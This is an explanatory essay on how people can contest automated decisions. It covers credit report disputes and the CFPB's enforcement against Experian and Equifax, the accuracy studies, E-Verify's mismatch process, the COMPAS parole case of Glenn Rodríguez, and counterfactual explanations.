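When the investigation ends, the bureau should tell the consumer what it decided. The CFPB alleges that some of Experian's letters say only that the disputed item "was either updated or deleted", and that others report an update but show identical versions of the account from before and after the investigation.

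The CFPB found letters from Equifax that described the same item as both verified and deleted. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 consumers that investigations were still in progress when they had already ended. In 2020, it found that letters to about 50,000 people had wrongly described their bankruptcies as "discharged" instead of "dismissed". A dismissal ends the case without releasing the person from their debts, as a discharge would.

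Information that a bureau deleted after a dispute may later return to the consumer's file. The FCRA's term for this is "reinsertion." A bureau may reinsert an item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the consumer within five business days, name the furnisher involved, and tell her that she can add a statement to her file.

Suppose the bank agrees to delete the $2,000 entry but later sells the disputed debt to a collection company, which reports it again. Experian's safeguards allegedly stop only the original furnisher from restoring a deleted entry, so the debt would reappear under the collector's name. The CFPB argues that Experian could catch many such cases by comparing the original creditor, the balances and the date the consumer first fell behind.

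Equifax had a similar weakness. It blocked a returning item only if certain fields matched the deleted record exactly or almost exactly, so an item could reappear if a new furnisher reported it. Sometimes Equifax had erased the earlier record completely and had nothing to compare the returning item with.

Equifax also had no dispute code for reinsertion, and it treated a complaint about a debt that had reappeared as if the consumer had never disputed it before. But if she filed more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed the later ones were frivolous unless she supplied new information. She may have had none, since her original evidence had already been enough to get the debt removed.

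It is hard to say how common reinsertion is. In a 2004 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, 13 percent of people who had gotten disputed information removed said that it later came back. That was only about 25 people, and another 15 percent didn't know.

In March 2022, Equifax introduced a coding error that meant disputing a debt in collection could create a duplicate of it in the consumer's file. The error affected 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

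Another coding error that March shows a limit of the dispute process. For about three weeks, some credit scores were calculated with a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 lost 25 points or more. A consumer could have checked every account in her file and found nothing to dispute, because the error was in the calculation. In 2026, Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the wrong scores (Law360, *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*).

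### Experian's defence

Experian asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the CFPB had sued too late and had not shown that any file was inaccurate or that anyone was harmed. It also argued that courts had repeatedly accepted the ACDV procedure, and that no court had required a bureau to detect a deleted debt when a new furnisher reported it.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected most of these arguments in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so the order did not decide what Experian had done.

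She held that sending an ACDV form and relying on the reply does not by itself prove a reasonable investigation. In the earlier cases Experian cited, the bureau had no reason to doubt the furnisher, whereas the CFPB alleges that Experian had evidence that some furnishers were unreliable. She also noted that the statute does not limit the reinsertion rule to the original furnisher, but she left open whether difficulties in matching accounts might make Experian's conduct reasonable.

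Experian did win on the question of harm. The CFPB had claimed that the inaccurate codes and the excessive reliance on furnishers were unfair practices under a separate consumer protection law. The judge dismissed both claims because the agency had described only potential harm and had not alleged, for example, that the codes prevented furnishers from resolving disputes correctly. The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board had a similar problem in 2006, when they could not establish how often failing to forward documents led to a wrong result. The codes lose information, but nobody seems to have measured how many false entries stay on credit reports because of it.

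The judge also dismissed some claims about past conduct because they were filed too late, but let the CFPB amend its complaint. The CFPB amended it twice, and in October 2025 the court refused to dismiss the latest version. In January 2026, the court rejected Experian's defence that the CFPB had delayed unreasonably, but allowed four others that the CFPB had challenged, according to the law firm Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, lists the case as in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

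After a change of policy, the CFPB dropped six other enforcement actions that involved the FCRA but continued this lawsuit, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

### Why does the furnisher judge its own facts?

The industry's best argument is that the furnisher, such as a bank, has the records. A credit bureau did not make the loan or receive the payments, so it often can't tell whether a borrower paid on time. The bank can look that up, and in an ordinary dispute it will probably be right.

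Volume and cost also favour a simple form. In 2006, bureaus received about 4 billion updates a month from more than 30,000 furnishers, and e-OSCAR charged furnishers 25 cents for each ACDV. Human review would cost much more. Spending 20 minutes on each of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes would require about 1,600 full-time employees.

The payment company Visa told the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board that lenders already need accurate records to collect debts, report to regulators, and keep their customers. Visa also warned that because furnishers report to bureaus voluntarily, some would stop if new duties and lawsuits made reporting too expensive, and lenders with less information would charge borrowers more. The bureaus' trade association said that a consumer's documents are not always genuine, because some credit repair companies submit forged letters from lenders.

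The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy nonprofit, thinks the design is biased. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019) calls the bureaus' habit of adopting furnishers' answers "parroting". In 2009, the Center found that bureaus used the same four or five dispute codes more than 80 percent of the time. It also found that furnishers often checked only whether the ACDV matched their own computer systems, which had probably caused the error.

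Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the fact that the bureaus' customers are lenders and debt collectors, while a consumer who dislikes Equifax's service can't take her file elsewhere. In 2006, the Center and other consumer groups also argued that a furnisher can benefit from reporting a false debt, because a bad credit report limits the consumer's access to cheaper loans and so pressures her to pay even if she owes nothing.

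Visa's argument about incentives is strongest for a bank that wants to keep a current customer. It is much weaker for a company that bought an old debt, which has no customer relationship to protect and may not have the original records. The argument from volume is also weaker than it looks, because a bureau would not need to examine every dispute by hand. Software could flag impossible answers, and employees could focus on those and on cases where the consumer's documents contradict the furnisher.

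The CFPB's order requires Equifax to do something close to this. Furnishers still answer disputes, but Equifax must evaluate their answers before adopting them. When an answer is illogical, Equifax must try to resolve the problem, asking the furnisher for more information if necessary. It must also track which furnishers give illogical answers or attract repeated disputes, and be ready to remove the data of those that keep failing to investigate disputes.

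Consumers must be able to choose from all of Equifax's dispute codes, and Equifax's letters must list the codes it sent. Under such a rule, the borrower with the settled debt could at least find out that the bank had received a general question about her account status. She could then file again with the right code.

Wu and colleagues at the National Consumer Law Center want bureaus to reach their own conclusions and consumers to have a right to appeal the results. In 2006, the Center and its allies proposed that a furnisher should have to produce documents that support its version, such as a signed application when a consumer says someone forged her signature. This would probably help most with old debts that companies have bought and resold, since a collector that could not find the paperwork would lose the dispute.

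## How often do credit disputes succeed, and is the credit decision made again?

In the best study available, about four in five people who disputed an entry got at least one change to their credit reports, but fewer than two in five got all their disputes resolved. A corrected file produces a new credit score the next time a lender asks for one. But a lender that has already refused an applicant often expects her to apply again, and nobody seems to have counted how many refused applicants get a loan after a correction.

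### What the FTC found in 2012

In 2003 Congress told the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. The FTC published the main results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012). Researchers mailed invitations to randomly selected consumers, and 1,001 people took part. They reviewed 2,968 reports from the three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The response rate was only 3.9 percent, but the FTC found that participants were similar to people who had not responded on most factors that might affect a score, and it expected any bias to be modest.

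A study associate went through the reports with each participant and looked for potentially material errors, meaning errors in the kinds of information used to calculate credit scores, such as late payments or debts in collection. A wrong address did not qualify, because FICO, which calculated the study's scores, does not factor addresses into its scores.

Participants then disputed the errors through the ordinary process. Meanwhile, FICO calculated a provisional score for each disputed report as if everything the participant alleged were true. When the disputes ended, the associates obtained new reports. If a bureau had changed every disputed item, the researchers used the provisional score. If it had changed only some, FICO calculated another score with just those changes. This process recomputed credit scores, not loan decisions.

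| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had at least one score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

A risk tier is a range of scores that lenders treat as similarly risky, so moving to a better one can mean a lower interest rate. A one-point rise can matter if it moves someone into a better tier, but a 25-point rise within a tier may make little difference.

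Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 97 had every disputed item changed as they asked, 109 had some but not all changed, and 56 had none changed. The share of items changed was lower than the share of people who got at least one change. The bureaus changed 395 of 708 disputed items about credit accounts and 267 of 502 about debts in collection.

These figures do not measure how many of the disputed facts were false. Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee that the study treated a change to a report as confirming the error. But a bureau must also delete an entry that it cannot verify, so some of the confirmed errors may have been accurate debts whose creditors did not respond. Some of the 56 people whose reports were not changed may also have been right, and the FTC had no way to check. Participants mostly disputed negative entries, so the study could not estimate how many errors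 make people look more creditworthy than they are.

Most of the score changes were small. Scores rose on 195 reports, by less than 10 points on 66 of them and by more than 25 points on 62. The FTC reported that only one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points. But if the bureaus had accepted every allegation, 150 reports would have gained more than 25 points. Harm from credit report errors could therefore be more than twice as common as in the confirmed cases, depending on how often consumers were right in the disputes they lost.

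In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up with 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, and 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up their disputes. The follow-up also found that deleted negative information had returned for two people, about 1 percent of those whose reports the bureaus had changed. That is far below the 13 percent in the Government Accountability Office's 2004 survey, though both figures are based on very few cases.

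The FTC declined to recommend legislation because so few people had taken part in the follow-up, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). It did recommend that bureaus explain the results of their investigations better.

### Newer measurements

Consumer Reports, a consumer nonprofit, surveyed 4,308 volunteers about their credit reports for *Credit Checkup* (2024). Of those who checked a report, 44 percent said they had found an error. In all, 34 percent found one in their personal information, such as a misspelt name or an old address, and 27 percent found one about a debt. A quarter of all respondents said they could not access a report.

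Consumer Reports' 27 percent is close to the FTC's 26 percent for potentially material errors, but the two figures are hard to compare. Consumer Reports recruited volunteers, and people who suspected an error may have been more likely to take part. Nobody checked their answers or followed their disputes.

In a nationally representative Consumer Reports survey of 2,087 adults in October 2023, only 11 percent of those who had ever checked a credit report said they had spotted an error. The FTC's participants read three reports with expert help, while these respondents were recalling reports they had read alone, perhaps years before, so the 11 percent figure does not show that errors had become rarer since 2012.

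The bureaus' trade association says that credit files are 98 percent accurate and, according to the National Association of Realtors, dismissed a Consumer Reports investigation as "completely false and misleading". The FTC's data can produce a similar figure if a report counts as wrong only when its score rose by more than 25 points after a dispute. That happened with 62 of the 2,968 reports, or 2 percent. But each person has three reports, and a lender may look at all of them, so the share of people with an error is more useful to an applicant than the share of reports.

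Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, followed disputed accounts in the CFPB's sample of about five million anonymised credit records from one bureau. Furnishers must mark an account as disputed while a dispute is open. The accounts had been on file for more than two years on average before they were marked. After the mark appeared, credit scores rose by an average of 3 to 13 points, depending on the type of loan.

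A tenth of these consumers saw their credit scores rise by more than 40 points and another tenth saw them fall by 30 or more, though scores also move a lot from quarter to quarter without a dispute. Some scoring models ignore information while a bureau is investigating it, so part of the average gain may have been temporary. The data don't include what people disputed or who was right.

Sandler also found dispute marks on 2.8 percent of car loans in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 0.8 percent in majority-White ones. Lower average credit scores explain only part of this gap. People in majority-Black neighbourhoods may have more errors in their credit reports, or they may check their reports more often because lenders refuse them more often.

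None of the newer work repeats the FTC's procedure of finding errors, disputing them and recalculating the scores. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) still cites the FTC's 14-year-old finding that one in five people had a verified error and one in 20 had a serious one.

### Complaints to the CFPB

A consumer who loses a dispute can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau. The credit bureau has 60 days to respond. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) says the agency received more than 5.6 million complaints about financial products from January 2024 to June 2025. Almost 4.8 million were about credit and consumer reporting, including about 3.9 million about the three nationwide credit bureaus. Complaints about those three have risen by almost 3,000 percent since January 2020.

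About 52 percent of the complaints that the CFPB sent to the bureaus were about incorrect information or a poor investigation and came from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. The law requires the bureaus to review these complaints and report what they did.

About 90 percent of consumers who complain about the credit bureaus report an earlier dispute, but the bureaus often disagree that one took place. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian confirmed slightly more than consumers had reported. Differences between the people complaining about each bureau are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) had already found large, unexplained swings in the bureaus' answers. It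 gave inaccurate answers as the more likely cause, because consumers' own reports had hardly changed.

Responses have also become slower. For most of the period, TransUnion and Equifax took about 40 days and Experian took almost the full 60, but by mid-2025 all three averaged more than 50. A consumer who disputes an entry, waits a month and then complains could easily wait three months in total, longer than many home sellers would hold a sale open.

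Complaints against the credit bureaus rose from about 78,000 in 2017 to about 259,000 in 2020, but this does not mean that errors multiplied. Experian's *CFPB Factsheet* (2021) attributes the growth to a small group of very active complainants. The number of identifiable people submitting complaints rose from about 29,000 to 56,000 over the same period, so the average rose from 2.7 complaints per person to 4.6. Part of this increase is innocent, because since 2017 consumers have been able to complain about up to four companies in one session. The CFPB also mentions credit repair companies, advice on social media and, more recently, language models and AI agents.

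### Why relief rates fell, and what they measure

When a bureau changes a credit report in response to a complaint, it can close the complaint as resolved with relief. ProPublica (2026) analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for years, then fell sharply from the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax had no similar decline.

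ProPublica links the drops to the weakening of the CFPB. From February 2025, the agency's new leadership froze investigations, tried to fire most of the staff and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Equifax, by contrast, had agreed to its consent order shortly before.

The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit repair companies file many of them. TransUnion said it had begun sending poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel. Experian said it investigates all legitimate complaints but did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about its decline. The CFPB said that bots and credit repair companies had flooded the system, but did not answer written questions about the fall in relief or its reduced enforcement.

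Illegitimate complaints are a problem, but they don't explain why Equifax's rate held up, since Equifax presumably received many of the same ones. Pressure from the consent order is a more plausible explanation, although the order doesn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB.

It is tempting to read the relief rate as the share of complaints that were valid. Its history makes this impossible to believe:

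| Year | Complaints closed with relief, as the bureaus reported them |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% across the three bureaus |
| 2021 | Under 2% across the three bureaus |
| 2022 | Most at TransUnion, nearly half at Experian, none at Equifax |
| 2024 | Nearly 20% at Experian |
| 2025 | Under 1% at Experian |

The first three rows come from the CFPB and the last two from ProPublica. The two sources may not cover exactly the same complaints, but no difference in coverage could explain swings this large. In 2021 the bureaus set aside most complaints without a proper review. They either suspected that a third party was involved or sent the complaints to their dispute departments and never reported the outcome. The next year they changed their procedures, and relief rose sharply at two of the three.

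The company also chooses whether to label an outcome as relief. In 2022 Equifax reported no relief, yet its letters to consumers described changes at rates similar to those of the other two bureaus. The complaints that TransUnion now redirects may still lead to corrections that do not appear in public data. Conversely, a bureau can report relief after deleting a true debt or, as the CFPB has often seen, after changing the wrong item.

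A valid complaint can also fail. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that a $240,000 student loan belonging to her ex-husband had cut her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice and then complained through the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She tried again with a letter in which the loan's account manager stated that she was not responsible for the debt, and TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

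### From a corrected file to a new decision

A credit bureau normally calculates a score when a lender requests one, by running a scoring model on the file's current contents. After the bureau corrects a file, the next score will therefore reflect the correction without any further request from the consumer. But a lender that obtained a score before the correction still has the old one.

Delay matters most for mortgage applicants, who may lose the house they are trying to buy while the bureau investigates. Mortgage lenders can use a faster service called rapid rescoring. The lender, usually through a company that resells the bureaus' reports, sends the bureau proof of the correct information, such as a creditor's letter confirming that an account is not the applicant's. The bureau then updates the file and supplies a new score, typically within days.

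An applicant cannot order a rapid rescore herself, so she has to persuade her loan officer to order one. Because she also needs documents, the service works much better for a debt that the creditor admits is wrong than for one it still insists is owed. Rapid rescoring also works when the facts have changed, for example when an applicant pays off a credit card and wants the lower balance included in her score. This makes it a tool for recourse as well as for contesting an input.

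While the application is open, the lender can put the new score through its approval process. This is the closest equivalent to recomputing the decision in ordinary US lending, but the new report will also include anything else that has changed since the first one, such as a new debt.

Lenders decide whether to reconsider a refusal. Some, particularly credit card issuers, will do so if an applicant calls soon afterwards with new information. An applicant has the best chance if the refusal is recent and the lender gave the false entry as the reason. Once the credit report is out of date or the lender's terms have changed, she will probably have to apply again. A new application brings a new credit check, which the FTC lists among the factors in credit scores, so reapplying can lower her score by a few points.

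If a borrower signed a loan at a higher rate because of an error, a better score afterward does not lower that rate. She would have to refinance or negotiate with the lender.

The FTC's study found 52 people whose corrected credit scores might get them a cheaper car loan, but it did not report whether any of them had been refused credit because of the error or whether a lender had reconsidered. The best measure of whether disputes work would be the share of refused applicants who get the loan after a successful dispute, but no estimate of that share appears to exist.

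### Equifax's wrong scores

Credit decisions affected by the Equifax score error of 2022, in which software used the wrong date, should have been unusually easy to make again. Manins (2026), in *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, dates the problem to between 17 March and 8 April 2022. Equifax publicly admitted it that August, about four months after it ended. By then, many of the lenders that had received a wrong score must have finished with the applications.

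Equifax said the information in people's credit reports was unaffected, so nobody had to prove that a debt was someone else's, and no furnisher had to check its records. Equifax could run the correct calculation on the same files and tell each lender the right score. A lender that had kept the application could have applied its March 2022 rules to that score. For many applicants the decision would have been the same, but the lender could have offered the others the loan or the better rate they should have received.

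Consumers sued Equifax around the time of its admission. After four years of litigation, Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million, which the consumers' lawyers called by far the largest class-action settlement under the FCRA. Equifax denies breaking the law. The settlement covers around 4 million people and still needed a judge's approval when Manins reported it.

Manins describes a cash remedy and does not mention lenders running any decision again. If all 4 million people claimed, each would get $25 before legal fees, though payments will be larger if fewer do. Everyone with a valid claim will "receive the same treatment", so someone whose score was a few points off would get as much as someone who lost a mortgage. People with large losses can opt out and sue on their own, but they would need to show what the lender would have done with the correct score, which a rerun in 2022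 would have shown directly.

By 2026, a rerun would be much less useful. Many applicants will have found another loan or given up on the house, and a lender could hardly be expected to offer March 2022 interest rates. After four years, money may be the only practical remedy. Such delays are a good argument for rerunning decisions within weeks of finding an error.

Some lenders may have reconsidered applications on their own, but Manins reports none, and the settlement does not depend on whether they did.

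### E-Verify, a system that expects to decide again

E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether new employees may legally work, handles contested results very differently. Nearly 1.4 million employers were using it in mid-2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute. The Associated Press' *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility?* reports that employers ran about 43.5 million checks in fiscal 2024.

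The Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* describes how E-Verify works. The employer enters details such as the worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the system compares them with federal records. If they do not match, it issues a tentative nonconfirmation, which the worker can contest with the agency whose records disagree. The result changes to "Employment Authorized" if she succeeds, or to a final nonconfirmation if she loses or does nothing, in which case the employer may dismiss her.

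The first result is therefore explicitly provisional, and the employer may not dismiss the worker because of it while she is contesting it. When the agency resolves the mismatch in her favour, the original case gets a new result. She does not have to reapply for the job, whereas a refused borrower may have to apply again after winning a dispute.

Few workers ever need this procedure. Jenks, who wants Congress to make E-Verify mandatory, gave a House committee the outcomes as of 26 September 2025:

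| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Confirmed almost instantly | 97.8% |
| Confirmed after an initial mismatch | 0.19% |
| Mismatch contested, worker found unauthorised | 0.03% |
| Mismatch not contested | 0.52% |
| Unresolved or still in process | 1.46% |

About six workers overcame a mismatch for every one who contested and lost. At fiscal 2024 volume, 0.19 percent would be more than 80,000 people a year. People who know they are not authorised have little reason to contest, so the ratio does not mean that most mismatches are mistakes. But the uncontested cases may also include some authorised workers, perhaps because their employers never told them about the mismatch. The National Immigration Forum's *Error Rates in E-Verify* reports that workers successfully contested 52,280 mismatches in fiscal 2017, 13.6 percent of the total.

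E-Verify has an easier task than a lender because it answers one yes-or-no question by comparing records, and the government both keeps the records and issues the result. In lending, a correction has to pass from the furnisher through the bureau to the lender. Credit scoring would still allow a lender to treat a refusal as provisional, as E-Verify does with a mismatch, while the bureau investigates a dispute. The lender could then rerun the application with the corrected report. The main drawback is that it would have to keep its offer open for a month or more.

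E-Verify also had a fault that is useful to compare with Equifax's. In a notice, E-Verify (2025) warned that some mismatch cases referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025 may have ended in a final nonconfirmation even though the worker had gone to a Social Security office to resolve the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DHS E-Verify System Error May Require Employer Correction* reports that the government told employers not to dismiss a worker because of that result and to run the check again by creating a new case for her. But only the employer could create the new case, so a worker who had already lost her job depended on her former employer to read the notice and act on it.

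## How can a person tell which fact changed the outcome?

In July 2016, New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had gone to prison as a teenager for his part in a fatal armed robbery. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. One of the board's reasons was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". COMPAS is commercial software that turns answers to a questionnaire into scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret.

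In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, traced Rodríguez's score to a single answer. New York's version of COMPAS uses a prisoner's official disciplinary record, but the evaluator also answers question 19, on whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had wrongly ticked yes. Rodríguez could see the mistake on his form, but not how much weight the software gave it.

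Rodríguez worked that out by comparing forms with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man had a yes for that question, and his score fell from 8 to 1 when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer. Rodríguez complained in writing, and a rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. In January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score, and it granted him parole.

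Wexler gives a different account in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). In that version, Rodríguez could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it because he did not know the weights. The longer account is more convincing because it describes the comparisons and quotes the coordinator's letter. If it is right, Rodríguez showed the error's effect about as well as an outsider could, and his challenge failed because nobody reran the assessment.

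It is also unclear whether a correct score would have freed Rodríguez in 2016, since the board released him six months later while his score was still wrong. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, found that the board sometimes refused people with low COMPAS scores. In 90 percent of the interviews they sampled, it refused parole at least partly because of the original crime. Rodríguez therefore had to show how the answer affected his score and how the score affected the board's decision.

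New York courts do not always demand proof that an error was decisive. In one parole appeal published by New York State courts, officials had described two of a prisoner's COMPAS risk factors as "high" when they were "medium". The court required a proper administrative review because the error "may have affected" the decision. This test is much easier to meet for someone who cannot see the formula. But the state had conceded that error. In *Amaker v. Schiraldi*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected a prisoner's complaint about alleged falsehoods in his COMPAS report because he had not plausibly alleged that they were errors.

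New York's formula remained secret after Rodríguez left prison. In 2022 Martha Rayner, a law professor, asked the state's prison department for the formulas and cutoffs. In *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023), Judge Platkin ruled that they were trade secrets, partly because another vendor could use them to supply the same software much more cheaply.

This worry is reasonable for a public records request, but it applies much less to a prisoner who sees the formula under a court order that forbids sharing it. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that criminal proceedings should not recognise a trade secret privilege. She reports in Washington Monthly that the developer of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, already shows defendants its source code under protective orders. The developer claims 54 percent of the US market, so disclosure on these terms has evidently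 not ruined its business.

### How common are wrong inputs to COMPAS?

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) count 137 inputs on the COMPAS questionnaire and warn that even a 1 percent error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form.

That claim is somewhat too strong. If each of the 137 entries independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about three quarters of forms would have at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.99¹³⁷), and about 40 percent would have two or more. Many of those errors would not affect a given score, because each score uses only some of the inputs. Rudin and colleagues list 28 inputs to the violence score, so about a quarter of violence scores would depend on at least one wrong entry. The 1 percent rate is an illustration, and nobody outside the company and its customers seems able to measure the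 real one.

Rudin and colleagues found signs of error in Broward County, Florida, where they compared COMPAS scores with public criminal records. Some people with long or serious records had the lowest possible score. A score that looks too high might reflect a risk factor missing from the public data, but one that looks too low is harder to explain, because according to the software's documentation only a person's age and age at first arrest can reduce it. The researchers conclude that someone probably entered these people's histories wrongly or left them out, though they cannot check this without the COMPAS formula.

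People with falsely low scores have no reason to complain, so contestation will not reveal these errors, which can be dangerous. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

A simple system makes the effect of a typing error easy to calculate, though it can still contain such errors, as California's did. Rudin and colleagues argue that courts should replace COMPAS with models that use little more than age and the number of past crimes. In several datasets, such models predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. A judge could apply them without a calculator, and so could a prisoner who wanted to know what a correction would change.

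### Counterfactual explanations

When the formula is secret or too complicated to follow, a decision maker can still offer a counterfactual explanation. To produce one, software searches for the smallest change to the person's data that would change the decision. The software only has to submit inputs and read the results, so the decision maker does not need to disclose the formula or even understand it.

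Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations in 2017, wrote that counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions" because they show people which factors mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Wachter and her colleagues never showed how to adapt the method to this purpose or when such a challenge should succeed.

Huang and Grote test the idea on Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. Suppose her file lists a ratio of 50 percent, her true ratio is 30 percent, and the bank would approve her at anything under 40. If the bank tells her, "With a ratio below 40 percent, we would have approved you," she can work out that the bank has the wrong ratio and that the error changed the outcome.

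But many counterfactuals are true at once. It may also be true that the bank would have approved her if her deposit had been $15,000 larger. If the bank tells her that instead, she will start saving and never learn about the false ratio. The software cannot detect which entry is wrong, so it would select the ratio only by luck.

Asking for the smallest change does not solve this, because someone has to decide whether $15,000 is a smaller change than ten percentage points, and that choice influences which explanation the applicant gets. Huang and Grote worry about what Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking", in which a decision maker picks explanations that serve its own interests. For example, a bank that suspected an error in Aisha's file could truthfully tell her about the deposit instead.

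The bank can't simply give her every counterfactual either. Huang and Grote point out that an employer's model might reject a woman who is not white, and would still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but would accept her if both were. To be sure of finding such cases, someone has to test every combination of suspect facts. For n facts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten facts, even if each fact has only one alternative value.

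Huang and Grote's recommendation to show Aisha her record is clearly better for finding a false fact, because she can check every entry without knowing anything about the model. Even so, Rodríguez noticed the wrong answer on his form only after the board had refused him.

She also cannot tell from a record whether an error affected the decision. The main reasons in a US refusal notice narrow the search somewhat, but somebody has to run the model again to get the result on the corrected facts.

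### When does a proven error make a decision wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues try to state exactly what a person has to show. As before, x stands for the applicant's true values, x′ for the values on file, m for the model and t for the threshold. They add p(x), the true probability that someone with the values x will repay. There are then two decisions to compare:

correct decision: approve if p(x) > t

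actual decision: approve if m(x′) > t

In their terms, a decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from the correct one. Correctness depends on the applicant's true record, not on whether they would in fact have repaid. If the true record points to default, a refusal is correct even if the applicant would later have won the lottery and paid everything back. The lender accepted some mistakes of this kind when it chose its threshold.

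The theorem about wrong facts assumes that the model decides correctly whenever it has the true values. Suppose the model originally used the values x′, and an applicant proves that her true values are x. If the model decides differently on x, that new decision is correct by assumption, so the original decision was incorrect and she can contest it.

The proof takes one line, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumption. Freiesleben and colleagues built a deliberately bad model for other purposes, and it is a good test of that assumption. Each applicant has one feature, x, a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. But its model estimates that probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the estimate falls as x rises above 0.5.

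| True value (and true probability) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Approve | Refuse |

If a model is bad enough, rerunning it with a corrected fact does not show whether the original decision was right. Suppose an applicant was refused and her file lists a value of 0.20. If she proves that the value is 0.60, the rerun correctly changes the refusal to an approval. If the true value is 0.26, the rerun also produces an approval, but the original refusal was correct and the approval is wrong. If the file lists 0.80 and the true value is 0.90, the rerun produces another refusal, and both refusals are wrong.

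Still, the theorem holds even if the model is right only about this applicant's true values. The lender would also struggle to deny that the model is right about them. If it told the applicant at 0.26 that her approval would be a model error, it would have to explain why it approves everyone else at 0.26. She has a good claim to the same treatment, whether or not the model is accurate.

Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court and the two sides negotiate instead. An argument based on the lender's own standards should carry weight with the lender, but it carries less with a parole board, which has never promised to release everyone below a certain score. Huang and Grote set such cases aside by assuming that the decision is fully automated. When a person makes the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how that person used the model's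 output.

### Why explanations reveal only an error nearby

If an applicant cannot get a rerun, she might try to use an explanation of the model to challenge it. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common kinds of explanation and conclude that each can show, at most, that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

Researchers trained models on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. For refused applicants, they searched for the closest counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to approval. One person was refused a loan of 1,344, but the model would have approved the same person for 1,382.

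This looks absurd, since people expect a lender to be less willing to lend a larger amount. The applicant might reasonably say that two almost identical requests should get the same answer. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the comparison does not show whether the lender should have approved 1,344 or should refuse 1,382 as well. In the table above, an applicant at 0.20 could point to the approval at 0.26 in the same way, but there the approval is the mistake.

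LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) gives even weaker evidence. It generates many slightly altered versions of the same loan applicant's data, collects the model's estimate for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features raise or lower the estimate for data close to hers. LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, again suggesting that asking for more would help.

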